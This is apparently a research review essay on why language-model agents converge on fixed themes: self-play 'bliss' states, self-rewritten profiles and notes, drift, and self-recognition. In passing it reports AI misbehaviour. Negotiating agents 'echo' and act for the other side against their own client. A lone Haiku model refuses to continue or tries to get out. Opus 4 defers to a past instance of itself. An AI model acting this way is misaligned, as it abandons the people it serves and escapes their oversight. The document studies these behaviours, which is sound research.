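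In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how agents rewrite descriptions of themselves. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. Each agent began with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One was a teacher looking for her lost pupils, and another was a raider who despised weakness. Each agent could edit a copy of its profile but not the original, and it saw both on every turn.

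An agent could revise its copy only when it reflected. It rated the importance of each memory it recorded on a scale from 1 to 10. When the scores of new memories added up to a set total, the software showed it the most important ones alongside the two profiles. The prompt told the agent to revise its identity only if these experiences had genuinely changed it, and added that most reflections change nothing.

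The main experiment had nine runs of up to 300 time steps, three at each of three rates of water loss. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which (24%) concerned self-deception. The teacher wrote, "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid." A cult leader's boundary was nearly the opposite of spiritual bliss, a promise not to use spiritual language to hide a desire for power.

The agents added similar rules even though their profiles were very different, which is roughly what an attractor would produce. But any attractor was weak, since three-quarters of the new boundaries were about other things. Some agents' original profiles were also already close to the theme. An exiled negotiator wrote a rule against passing off inaction as strategy, but her original profile already included an instruction to trust no one, "least of all myself".

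A single agent could also supply several of the 27. Hale, a water trader who profits from shortages, revised its profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and finally described itself as "capable of self-deception". In six of the other runs, Hale died before it could reflect, so the new rules come only from agents that lived long enough to write them. Ng and colleagues also chose the self-deception category after reading the rules, and no independent reader checked their sorting.

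A second experiment varied how many important memories an agent needed before it could reflect. Each setting had one run of 40 time steps with all 25 agents.

| Total importance needed | Agents that revised their profile | Average time of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | step 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | step 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | step 35.0 |

More frequent reflection brought earlier and more frequent revisions. This is close to automatic, because reflecting more often gives an agent more chances to revise. The result also doesn't show that repeated rewriting pushes a profile further in one direction, because the eight agents that revised did so only once each.

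### What could explain the self-deception rules

Haiku 4.5 might write rules about self-deception in any setting. It commented on its own conversations more than other models did in the self-play experiments, and its developer trained it to be honest.

It could also come from the prompt, which makes the agent examine itself by showing it an old and a new version of itself and having it decide whether it has changed. The scoring guide gives the highest importance to memories of upholding or betraying a central value, so moral questions are especially likely to trigger a reflection and then to appear in it.

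Or the surroundings could be responsible. An agent that wanders a desert without finding water has many failed plans to account for, and self-deception is a natural explanation for some of them.

Ng and colleagues did not test agents without assigned moral profiles while keeping the model, prompts and desert the same. If a quarter of the new rules still concerned self-deception, the profiles would not be the cause. If the theme disappeared, it might have come from a conflict between the profiles and the model's training.

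Even this control could not separate the effects of the model, the prompt and the desert. That would require trying other models, hiding the original profile during reflection, and providing plenty of water. The experiment's mildest setting is a poor substitute for plentiful water. The central source produced about 37 units per step, more than the agents' combined basic water loss of 25, but the agents were still told there was too little for everyone. Only three of the 25 agents survived in the one run at that setting that Ng and colleagues report in detail.

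They also measured only what the agents wrote about themselves, not whether an agent with a new rule against self-deception behaved differently.

### Restoring the description but keeping the memory

Tallam (2026) did look at behaviour in *Layered Mutability*. He gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful answers and openness about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the new description was in place, a user kept rewarding the agent for speed and confidence, and the agent could store these exchanges in memory. Tallam then restored the original description without changing the memory.

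Another model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as whether to install a security patch when some of the data is missing. The averages were:

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
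| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in style that survived was

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained after Tallam restored the original description, and the agent's behaviour no longer matched that description.

Tallam interprets this as a ratchet, in which a change becomes harder to undo once it has spread into memory. The experiment doesn't fully support that reading. The stored exchanges showed a user who wanted fast, confident answers, and an agent with the original description could reasonably have given them. It might have stored the same preferences and ended up with the same style even if nobody had changed its description, but Tallam did not test this.

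His second experiment compared 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. It replaced the judge with a measure of how far each answer's meaning was from that of the answer given with the original description and no memory. The same kind of ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Haiku. But the memory was a list of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks, and neither model added to it.

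Tallam concedes that this design can't separate the lasting effect of memory from the general effect of extra text. In fact, the changed description could not have had a lasting effect in this design, because the list would have been identical without the change. The restored condition differs from the original only by the 50 extra items in the context. The high ratios show that unrelated text in memory can change an answer about as much as a new self-description can.

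Both experiments do help to locate the state of the loop. If d is the self-description and m is everything the agent loads from memory, then

next answer ~ P( · | d, m, task)

Restoring d alone changes only part of what the model reads, but restoring both d and m brings back the original probabilities. If the owner of the rain-gauge agent deletes a sentence about patience from its instructions, the agent could still write about patience because 30 old notes praise it. To know the agent's state, the owner has to check every file it loads.

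### Three years of the same places

Everyday material can keep coming back as persistently as mysticism does. Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, describes a system from the company Latrix that simulates the life of an invented character. A model writes events, the software summarises them into a description of the character's current life, and the model uses this description to write more events. In a compressed simulation of three years, the character's life got stuck in several ways:

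- A few familiar places kept returning as the setting for new events.
- Old assumptions about the character's situation persisted after later events had contradicted them.
- Other people came back to give advice or comfort, but rarely became lasting relationships.
- The character kept gathering rankings, deadlines and interview plans without deciding whether to continue studying.

Li calls this self-locking. The daily events differed in their details, but they kept playing the same parts in the character's life.

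The character's surroundings offered little protection because the model wrote most of them. The same loop produced the character's acquaintances, opportunities and thoughts, so the surroundings were mostly not outside input in the sense used here, although the simulation also had access to some information about the real world. A rain gauge does provide outside input, because the weather doesn't depend on yesterday's notes.

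The evidence from the three years consists of judgements about one simulated life and includes no counts. To measure repetition, Li had eight models each write 40 days in the life of one character, with five events a day. On average, between 95.2% and 97.6% of the actions in any five-day stretch belonged to a category that had already appeared.

That figure follows almost automatically from the method. Each model's 200 events fell into only 10 or 11 categories of action. With 11 categories, at most 11 events can be the first of their kind, so at least 189 of the 200 (94.5%) must count as repeats, whatever the character does.

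A finer sorting into themes has a similar weakness, because

share of repeats = 1 − (number of themes / number of events)

A model that wrote 24 themes in 200 events therefore scored 88%, and one that wrote 42 scored 79%. Both scores would rise if the simulation ran longer. The timing of new themes is more informative. Claude introduced 11 in the first ten days, then 6, 5 and 2. Qwen introduced 17, then 10, 7 and 8. New themes became rarer in both cases, but they would in a human diary too, and Li has none for comparison.

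All eight models also wrote about the same character, whose family and projects were natural subjects to revisit. In the run by ByteDance's Doubao, 63 of the 200 events concerned care for the character's father and family. When Li increased the randomness of the writing, that number fell to 42 and events about another existing subject rose from 27 to 45, but the number of action categories stayed at 11. Without a second character, we can't tell how much of the repetition comes from the models and how much from the description they all started with.

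Li also reports that changing how the system generates events reduced repeated themes from 61.8% to 39.4%. That would fit the idea that fresh material keeps a loop from settling. But Latrix keeps the method secret and ran the system only once with it and once without it, so nobody else can check what made the difference.

### Shortening the context doesn't reliably undo the change

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent whose behaviour has changed over a long session recovers after compaction, when the software replaces the conversation with a summary. The study used 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, which included 169 compactions. At various points the researchers copied the context, asked the agent a few unrelated questions in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the questions couldn't affect the session.

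They were looking for a change in manner. A model that normally says it has no preferences might, after hours of programming, name Python as its favourite language. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant style. Ding and colleagues compared these scores with the scores the model got after meaningless filler text of the same length:

gap = score after filler − score after the real session

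A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its usual style. The average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165, and compaction reduced it by only 0.03 on average, less than a fifth. In the one session studied most closely, compaction increased the gap about as often as it reduced it.

The gap was also already there at the first measurement, roughly a tenth of the way through a session, and then shrank slightly. For most of the session, it behaves more like a quick response to the kind of text in the context than like drift, which is what Ding and colleagues call it. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. This may explain why compaction does so little, since a summary of programming work is still about programming work. A file full of work notes could have the same effect at the start of every session, though nobody has tested that.

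The size of the effect is uncertain. Five judges disagreed even on whether the average gap was positive or negative, and two judges' combined scores showed no clear gap. The differences between models were more consistent. In the most closely studied session, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and Opus 4.1 had almost none. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 reached 1.20 and GPT-6 stayed near zero.

The tested models were also mostly reading another model's history presented as their own, as in Szeider's experiment with swapped histories. All 23 models in the main comparison read the same session, in which Claude had written the assistant's part. The tests across all 57 sessions mainly used Claude Sonnet 5, and 25 of those sessions came from OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Ding and colleagues state that they did not test how a model changes in response to its own earlier writing, which is what a notes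 loop depends on.

In nearly every model, a short reminder that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences restored the usual style. The reminder practically supplied the answer to a question about a favourite language. The result suggests that one prominent sentence in an agent's notes can outweigh a lot of other text, and that sentence could equally keep an unwanted habit going.

### A theme, a self-description and a routine

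These studies measured different things, and an agent can converge in one respect without converging in the others. The self-deception rules come closest to a fixed theme, meaning a subject that the notes keep returning to whatever the agent is doing. But they made up only a quarter of the new boundaries, and most agents wrote few rules or none.

A fixed self-description is harder to interpret, because a file also stays the same when nobody edits it. In the experiment that varied how often agents reflected, 67 of the 75 profiles were simply copied and never changed. Convergence would mean that different profiles became more alike as agents rewrote them. Tallam's results also show that even a perfectly stable description may not match the agent's behaviour.

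An agent can repeat a fixed routine even when its notes look new every day. Li's character kept postponing the same decision as the events around it changed, much as the island agent kept drawing new figures. A log of actions would reveal such a routine more reliably than the notes. A routine isn't necessarily a fault. The rain-gauge agent should check the gauge the same way every morning, and its owner would have reason to worry only if it kept doing so after the funnel was blocked.

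## Which causes of convergence need a second speaker

An agent that rereads its notes has nobody to thank, flatter or say goodbye to. If two conversing instances end in bliss because they do these things to each other, a lone agent should be less likely to end that way. But if the cause is that a model is reading its own words, the lone agent runs the same risk.

### The argument that the two loops are the same

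The argument for treating the loops alike is that North and South, the two invented instances, share all their weights, affect each other only through text, and keep nothing private from one call to the next. So when North reads South's message, a model is reading its own output, just as it is when Tuesday's session opens Monday's file.

Two models can converge without sharing weights. In one variation in the MATS catalogue, a Claude Sonnet model talked to Grok. The two invented a colour for the moment when AIs recognise each other, wrote a covenant to honour it, and ended by exchanging rows of symbols. Along the way, Sonnet remarked that they were stuck in a pattern, and Grok agreed. This is only one pairing, so it doesn't show how often different models converge like this.

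Conversing agents often have some context that they don't share. Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and real agents may have separate instructions. In the negotiations in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), each agent had its own goal, tools and reasoning, and only the messages passed between them. In free self-play, by contrast, both instances have practically the same instruction, so their contexts differ mainly in the role labels.

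Those labels are the more serious difficulty, because with them each instance always has a new message from someone else to answer. The argument also applies to notes only if a model responds in much the same way to the same text in a file.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found that the chat template, the set of markers that divides text into labelled turns, can change what a model writes about itself. Maczan asked eight small open models questions such as what it feels like to be them, with and without the template. With it, they disclaimed inner experience or abilities in 53% of answers and claimed to feel something in 1%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%, and the shift went the same way in all eight models. But agents normally run with the template, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when the same words move from a user's message to a file.

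Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, came closer to that test. They had Llama 3.1 70B read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by itself and some by four other models. The answers appeared as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without labels. At each word they measured the model's entropy, its uncertainty about what comes next:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Llama was more certain when reading its own answers in all three formats, and most certain when they also carried the "assistant" label. The base version, which had no chat training, showed almost none of this.

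A large model reacts to its own writing even when it is labeled as someone else's, which supports the argument, but the label changes how strongly the model reacts. G. and Lindsey didn't test files, tool results or long agent sessions. The argument shows that self-play needs no second set of weights, but it leaves open whether convergence needs a second role, in which the text arrives as another speaker's message and calls for a reply.

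### Small biases that build up

The best-known explanation of the bliss state doesn't require a second speaker. Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares the bliss state to an experiment in which someone repeatedly asked ChatGPT to produce the same photo five seconds later. After hundreds of rounds, only caricatures of Black people remained. Asking it to copy an image had the same effect. Alexander suggests that the model had a slight tendency to add diversity, too small to notice in one picture, and that the effect accumulated because each picture started from the last.

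He thinks Claude has a similarly slight spiritual leaning. Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and people with those traits often talk about consciousness. The leaning would show in a long conversation with no other subject, but not in an answer to a question about flatworm genetics.

Copying the images resembles a handover through notes alone, so this cause could also affect an agent's file. But under the formula for the long-run share of mystical notes, a small bias dominates only if each rewrite preserves most of the theme, and work on a rain gauge interrupts the theme.

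In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Fish wasn't surprised that two instances go to an extreme, but he was surprised that it was nearly always the same extreme. He guesses that the tendency toward it is slightly stronger than the others. That is plausible because small differences compound. In an invented example, two tendencies start equal, and one grows by 10% per message and the other by 5%. After 50 messages, the first is about ten times as strong as the second, because (1.10 / 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 10. After ten rereadings of a file, at the same rates, it is only 1.6 times as strong.

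A style or phrase put into the context does not always become more common. Bowman tried to start conversations in a style he had seen online, mixing end-times prophecy with computer-terminal text, but almost none of it appeared. An odd phrase in a notes file may likewise fade unless the model already tends to write that way.

The interviewer Clara Collier raised the best objection to this account. If each message exaggerates the one before, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it calms down into nearly empty messages. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that the messages might instead be growing simpler with each turn, because two speakers whose positions have converged have less left to say, and silence is the simplest message. The post's other candidates for what increases are confidence, talk about the conversation itself, and statements that neither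 speaker can contradict.

Confidence and self-reference could grow just as well in a file that one agent keeps rewriting. The other two causes depend on two positions converging. The post doesn't measure any of these four causes. It also suggests that limited memory might push models towards brief spiritual language, but 30 turns of a few hundred words fill only a small part of a 200,000-token context.

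### Agreement and praise

Chat models tend to agree with and flatter the people they talk to, which researchers usually attribute to training on human ratings. When two such models converse, each writes messages that the other can praise.

Ko and Geiping measured flattery in their debates, which they defined as praise of the partner or of the conversation. Models flattered more when they debated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated themselves. Some positions also softened. A GPT model told to oppose a policy could become more supportive as the debate went on, while Grok held an extreme position throughout.

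In negotiations staged by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a partner's influence sometimes led an agent to take on the partner's role, which they call echoing. For example, one agent was booking a hotel room for a customer within a budget, while the hotel's agent tried to raise revenue. In some conversations, the customer's agent began to talk and decide as if it worked for the hotel. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of deal, and it typically appeared after seven or more turns.

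Two agents can grow alike even when their private text differs. Models that reasoned privately before answering echoed only slightly less often than the others (32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7%), and reasoning for longer made no difference. Separate instructions didn't prevent echoing either, even when the agent was told that the hotel's revenue wasn't its concern.

But imitation may be only part of the cause. Customer agents took on the seller's role more often than sellers took on the customer's, and pure imitation should affect both sides about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data favours the company's side of such exchanges. A hotel agent that offers options and asks about preferences behaves much like an ordinary AI assistant, so some customer agents may have been slipping back into the role they learned in training. A lone agent could do that too.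 The small Qwen3 model in Strix's experiments kept offering more help even though nobody was there to accept it.

Two conversing copies can escalate their praise by answering each other's compliments, but an agent rereading its notes can't do this in the same way. Monday's session can write that its work was profound, and Tuesday's session can believe it, but Monday's session never gets a compliment back that it could answer with a stronger one. The praise can grow only once per daily session, and the notes may have no room for it.

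### Goodbyes that call for an answer

Bowman's account of the usual sequence suggests that the instances also converge because they keep talking after the conversation reaches a natural end. They thank each other, and each thank-you prompts a reply. When Anthropic let instances of Claude Opus 4 leave, they usually left before the conversation turned mystical, so the extra turns seem to have been important.

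In a test in the MATS catalogue, two instances still converged when one of them played a human user, which suggests that convergence doesn't depend on both speakers being assistants with nobody to help. The Grok conversation began with the pretend user, a bored office worker, asking about spreadsheets. Several turns later, both speakers were writing excitedly, partly in capitals, about fantasy football, a difficult video game and beer. In the Claude conversation, the two exchanged hearts and several goodbyes before the pretend user described closing the laptop.

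Having the model play a user therefore introduces new subjects but doesn't stop the escalation or the farewells. The test doesn't show whether a real person would stop them, because the pretend user had the model's own habits and brought in no outside facts.

A note can't set off a farewell loop, because the loop needs an obligation to reply and a note doesn't create one. If Monday's session writes goodbye, the software ends the session, and Tuesday's begins with the usual instruction to check the gauge. But software can impose an obligation to reply without being a speaker, if it keeps prompting the agent for another turn. The island agent that answered automatic prompts with single dots had no partner, but it was in much the same position as two instances that can't end their conversation.

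### Patterns that feed on themselves

A model tends to continue patterns already in its context. Once two messages have the same form, a third in that form becomes more likely, whoever wrote the first two.

In paraphrasing experiments by Wang and colleagues, models fell into cycles without any conversation. Over successive rounds, each paraphrase became easier to predict from the one before, and the earlier version became easier to predict from the later one, until the two predictions were about equally certain. Similar cycles appeared when models repeatedly polished a paragraph, clarified it, made it more formal or translated it back and forth.

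G. and Lindsey describe a process that could contribute. They compared the surprise S of the latest token with the model's uncertainty H just before it, and measured how much the uncertainty then changed:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

In ordinary web text, β was close to zero, so the model's predictions became more certain only when a token was more predictable than expected. In the chat format, β was strongly negative, and the predictions became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. Predictable text can therefore make the text that follows even more predictable.

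The largest models became more certain when they read their own answers, with entropy (H) falling by 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Because eᴴ is roughly the number of equally likely options, this is the equivalent of about 10 to 33% fewer options at each step. The effect was almost absent in models with around two billion parameters.

Repetition in the context can cause convergence without a partner, and its effect depends on how much text stays in view. In self-play or full-history replay, the model sees the same kind of sentence dozens of times, while a 150-word note may contain it once. A daily log falls between the two. If every entry ends with a reflection on patience, the next one probably will too.

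### Losing the assistant character

Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but the model can play many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this difference inside three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while it answered the same questions as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

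v = (average activity as the assistant) − (average activity in the other roles)

When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity of Llama or Gemma far away from the assistant end, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen more often claimed to be a person with a birthplace and years of experience. The link to spirituality seems to predate chat training, because two base models mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often when the researchers pushed them towards the assistant end.

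Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical ones about AI. Free self-play between Claude instances is mostly of the philosophical kind, so this drift could explain why it turns strange.

Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, which suggests that loss of character depends more on the latest message than on gradual buildup. If that holds generally, an agent rereading its own notes should drift less than two conversing copies. In self-play, the latest message comes from an instance that has already drifted. The rain-gauge agent instead receives a plain request for a reading each morning, which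 should return it to its usual character. An agent whose opening message invites it to reflect on its existence would not have that protection.

The evidence is only a correlation, because the simulated users were themselves responding to what the model had just said. Lu and colleagues also developed a tool that could provide a more direct test. If h is the model's activity at some point and τ is a chosen minimum, they replaced

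h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

This leaves h unchanged when it is close enough to the assistant end and otherwise moves it up to the minimum. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without reducing the models' abilities. Applying it to self-play and to a notes loop would show whether convergence in either depends on losing the assistant character.

The open Olmo models allow a rougher test, because their developers publish versions from successive stages of training. The author of the MATS catalogue suspected that models in long conversations fall back into the habits of a base model, and ran five self-play conversations at each of several stages:

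| Stage of training | What the conversations were like |
|---|---|
| Early training on example answers | Repeated lists of policies, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Late training on example answers | Whole paragraphs repeated word for word |
| Training on preferred answers | Varied, including programming lessons and a fantasy story with a plot |
| Early reinforcement learning | Varied, including physics and glowing squid |
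| Later reinforcement learning | Four of five reduced to calm phrases about being present together |

The calm, meditative style became common only late in training, after stages with much more variety. If it were left over from before chat training, it should have been strongest at the start. So a return to base-model habits can't be the whole explanation, though the evidence is limited because the versions come from more than one line of models and there are only five conversations.

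The same training stages cast doubt on another explanation for word-for-word loops, that a model's reaction to its own writing causes them. G. and Lindsey found that training a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on example answers made it more certain on its own text only under the "assistant" label. Under the "user" label, where a partner's messages appear, it was less certain on its own text than on other models'. Training on preferred answers extended the greater certainty to every format, but the loops were worst before that stage.

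Loss of character also can't account for GPT-5.2 and its career-planning templates. Those conversations went wrong because both speakers remained assistants.

### Favourite subjects and favourite methods

A model with no task may just do what it is inclined to do. This cause needs no second speaker, and it would explain why OpenAI's models built things both in Szeider's solitary runs and in self-play.

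The MATS catalogue includes an attempt to avoid the usual themes by instructing GPT-5.2 to talk like a person and not to design systems, write code, number its versions or discuss how AI thinks. The two instances began by discussing how busy days can all feel the same. By turn 22 they had built a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task, and by the end they were setting rules for writing a rough paragraph of a few sentences.

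A further version kept the prohibitions and also asked the instances to talk about climbing. In three runs they stayed on climbing, without the endless repetition of the earlier climbing conversation. But they analysed each slip as a chain of causes, much as they would have analysed a faulty procedure. Forbidding a theme and assigning a subject can therefore change what the model discusses without changing how it handles a subject. Similarly, an agent could write notes about rain gauges for a year and still converge in method.

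Claude may be inclined toward a subject without preferring it. One commenter on *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* argued that Claude's positive descriptions of bliss prove that it likes the state. The post's author replied that Claude would probably describe many other states as joyful too, and that if preferences determined what two free instances did, they should choose something Claude ranks more highly, such as designing a cheap water filter. Consciousness is also a less dominant subject than it appears in the famous transcripts. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, it was the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations.

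### Attention to itself, without a partner

In self-play, a model has a partner and also pays a great deal of attention to what it is. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied self-focus without a partner. They told a single instance to focus on its own focus, stay with the present state and keep feeding its output back into its input. After it responded, they asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was.

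For comparison, other instances wrote a history of the Roman Empire under similar instructions, produced ideas about consciousness, or received only the final question. Each model had 50 trials per condition. The table gives the share of final answers that reported an experience:

| Model | Focus on its own focus | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
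| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |

Six of the seven models produced such reports without a partner when instructed to attend to themselves. Writing about consciousness was not enough to produce them. So a note that discusses theories of consciousness may have little effect on the next session, while a note that tells the agent to attend to its present state could have a large effect.

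Opus 4, the model with the bliss state, is the exception. It reported experience in every trial even without preparation, so the experiment can't show that directing its attention to itself made a difference. Writing about consciousness made it report experience less often. Berg and colleagues think the topic triggered a disclaimer it had learned in training.

They compare their result with the spiritual bliss state and call it an attractor, but they tested something narrower. The prompt's wording suggested a repeated loop, but the experiment had only one instruction, one response and one question. A claim of experience is also very different from the gratitude, symbols and silence of the bliss state.

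Their main evidence for convergence is that different models chose similar adjectives for their state. The average similarity was only slightly higher after the instruction to focus (0.657) than after the Roman history (0.628). The statistical test greatly overstates the certainty because it treats 9,591 pairs formed from only 139 answers as independent evidence.

Two later papers give further reasons for caution. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) reports that answers varied more across repeated trials after this kind of prompt, but an attractor should make them more alike. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reused the prompt on small open models and reached the conclusion in its title.

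Another of Berg's experiments is closer to a notes loop. The models were first told to focus on themselves, then worked on paradoxes, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it is false. When asked afterwards about any inner conflict, they gave more self-aware answers than models that had written about Rome or consciousness. Earlier text about the model itself can therefore affect how it handles a later task, at least while all of that text remains in the context.

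### Does a model know its own notes?

A model could read a note as its own, as an instruction or as a stranger's text, and it might behave differently in each case. It has more difficulty recognising its own writing once the context in which it wrote the note is gone.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that, within a single conversation, models can tell when someone has inserted words into their responses by checking the words against what they had been about to say. G. and Lindsey tested how this works in Llama. They asked it to think of a food, let it choose freely, and then replaced its internal record of that request with the record of a request about haggis. Llama wrongly concluded that someone else had started its answer. The replacement had the same effect in all eight subjects they tried.

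An agent that rereads its notes in a later session no longer has the request and reasoning that produced them, so it can only use their style to judge whether it wrote them. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests this kind of self-recognition, in which a model judges authorship without any memory of writing the text.

The evidence that models can recognize their own writing is mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that several models could pick out their own summaries without special training. Lindsey cites a contrary result by Davidson and colleagues, whose models chose the answer that seemed best rather than identifying their own. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged texts written by all ten. Most of the models rarely said that a text was theirs, and when they had to name the author, they did little better than chance.

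Notes written in a drifted voice are even harder for an agent to recognise as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 different characters, then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. It answered yes for 89% of the librarian's summaries but only 5% of the pirate's. It also answered yes for text written by the base model, which had no chat training, so it was responding to an assistant-like style more than to its own authorship.

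When Llama was playing a character, it claimed that character's summaries as its own 78% of the time on average. This suggests that a session that starts as the ordinary assistant may read a mystical note as someone else's, while one that first loads a mystical description of itself may accept the note as its own and continue in the same voice. However, G. tested only one model, and one-sentence summaries are very different from a notes file.

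A model may also obey a note regardless of who wrote it. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes Opus 4 continuing a plan it believed an earlier instance had begun, and attributes this to excessive deference to a "user" who was really a past instance of itself. A model could defer in the same way to a note telling it to keep exploring stillness, especially if the software places the note among the instructions.

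Agents seldom have to guess whether they wrote a file, because the software usually labels it as their notes. Szeider's models accepted other models' histories when these were labelled as their own, and some changed how they described themselves to match. The label may therefore matter more than the model's ability to recognise its own style. Researchers could measure the label's effect by giving one model the same note as its own memory, as a user's instruction and as someone else's document, and comparing what it writes next.

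## Whether the same model ends in the same place in both settings

If a model has strong habits, they should appear with or without a partner. Szeider's lone agents can be compared with self-play conversations from the same five model families. Szeider gave every agent the same prompt to explore freely and ran each model three times for ten cycles. The self-play conversations varied more in prompt and length. The Claude conversations come from Anthropic, the GPT-5.2 ones from the MATS catalogue, and the Grok and Gemini ones from Lopez-Sola and colleagues.

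| Family | Self-play: version and set-up | What the conversations became | Alone: version | What the three lone runs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.1, 200 conversations of 30 turns, told it may act freely | Consciousness was the most common topic, and 32% ended in spiritual bliss | Opus 4.1 | Philosophised about its own nature (3) |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4, same set-up as Opus | Consciousness was the main topic in 72% | Sonnet 4 | Experimented on itself (2), philosophised (1) |
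| GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, 5 conversations of 30 turns, told to be a helpful assistant | Templates and procedures | GPT-5 | Built projects (3) |
| Grok | Grok 4.3, 5 conversations of 60 messages, told to explore whatever "calls to you" | Mostly stopped short of bliss, by a different route each time | Grok 4 | One run of each kind |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, same set-up as Grok | Spiritual bliss | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophised (2), experimented on itself (1) |

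Only Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 appear in the same version in both settings. The two Gemini models differ in both generation and size, so their row provides little evidence about any single model.

The stated prompt may not be the one that was used. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* noticed that the Opus 4.5 instances wrote from the start as if they knew they were both AIs. An instruction to be a helpful assistant doesn't include that information, so the commenter suspected that those conversations had used a different prompt.

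### Subjects seem to carry over

GPT-5 models build things in both settings, and Claude Opus turns to discussing its own nature in both. The GPT-5 models also use similar vocabulary in the two settings. Szeider found that the agents that built projects wrote about requirements, iterations and versions such as "v0.1". In the MATS conversation about a Growth Contract, the GPT-5.2 instances moved from version 3 to version 3.1.

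Grok is inconsistent both alone and in conversation. Grok 4 was the only model in Szeider's study to show all three patterns. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Grok 4.3's conversations varied from run to run, while most other models' conversations varied little. Claude Haiku, which Szeider didn't test, also behaves similarly with and without a partner. Two instances of Haiku 4.5 mostly discuss the conversation itself, and *Collapse Dynamics* reports that a Haiku model running alone refused to continue or tried to get out.

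The match across families is weaker evidence than it looks. Without Grok, four families remain. Three end up talking about themselves, and one, GPT-5, builds things. Randomly shuffling the four labels for the lone runs would still make GPT-5 the builder one time in four, and all four families would then match. Gemini's match also depends on counting mystical talk as talk about itself, and anyone choosing the labels has already seen both sets of results.

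Two other results don't fit the pattern. In Korpman's tests, Opus 4.5 was far more spiritual in a monologue than in self-play.

The other result comes from informal tests in which a person repeatedly sent Claude models only the word "hi". This resembles a lone run because the messages supply no subject. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded with fun facts about each number, though in self-play it usually asks about consciousness in its first message. Opus 3 emphasised the meditative rhythm of the exchange, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Most of these were single trials, but they suggest that what a model talks about depends partly on the setting.

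### Why lone agents don't end in thanks and emoji

The late stages of self-play, with their thanks, emoji and silence, are missing from Szeider's runs. For Opus 4.1, we can calculate how surprising this is. If it reached bliss alone as often as it does in self-play, the chance that three runs would all miss it is

0.68³ ≈ 0.31

Three runs are therefore too few to establish a gap. Eight runs without bliss would have been fairly good evidence of one, because 0.68⁸ is about 0.05.

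If the gap is real, the lone runs may have been too short. They contained only nine rereadings, though each Opus run produced roughly 13,000 tokens of responses. On Anthropic's own service, Lopez-Sola and colleagues limited each message to 400 tokens, so half a conversation came to at most 12,000 tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 reached the study's bliss phases within the first half. The amount of writing therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, but the number of times text is fed back to the model might. Filae's record also counts against run length as the explanation, since hundreds of free sessions brought no reported slide into thanks or silence.

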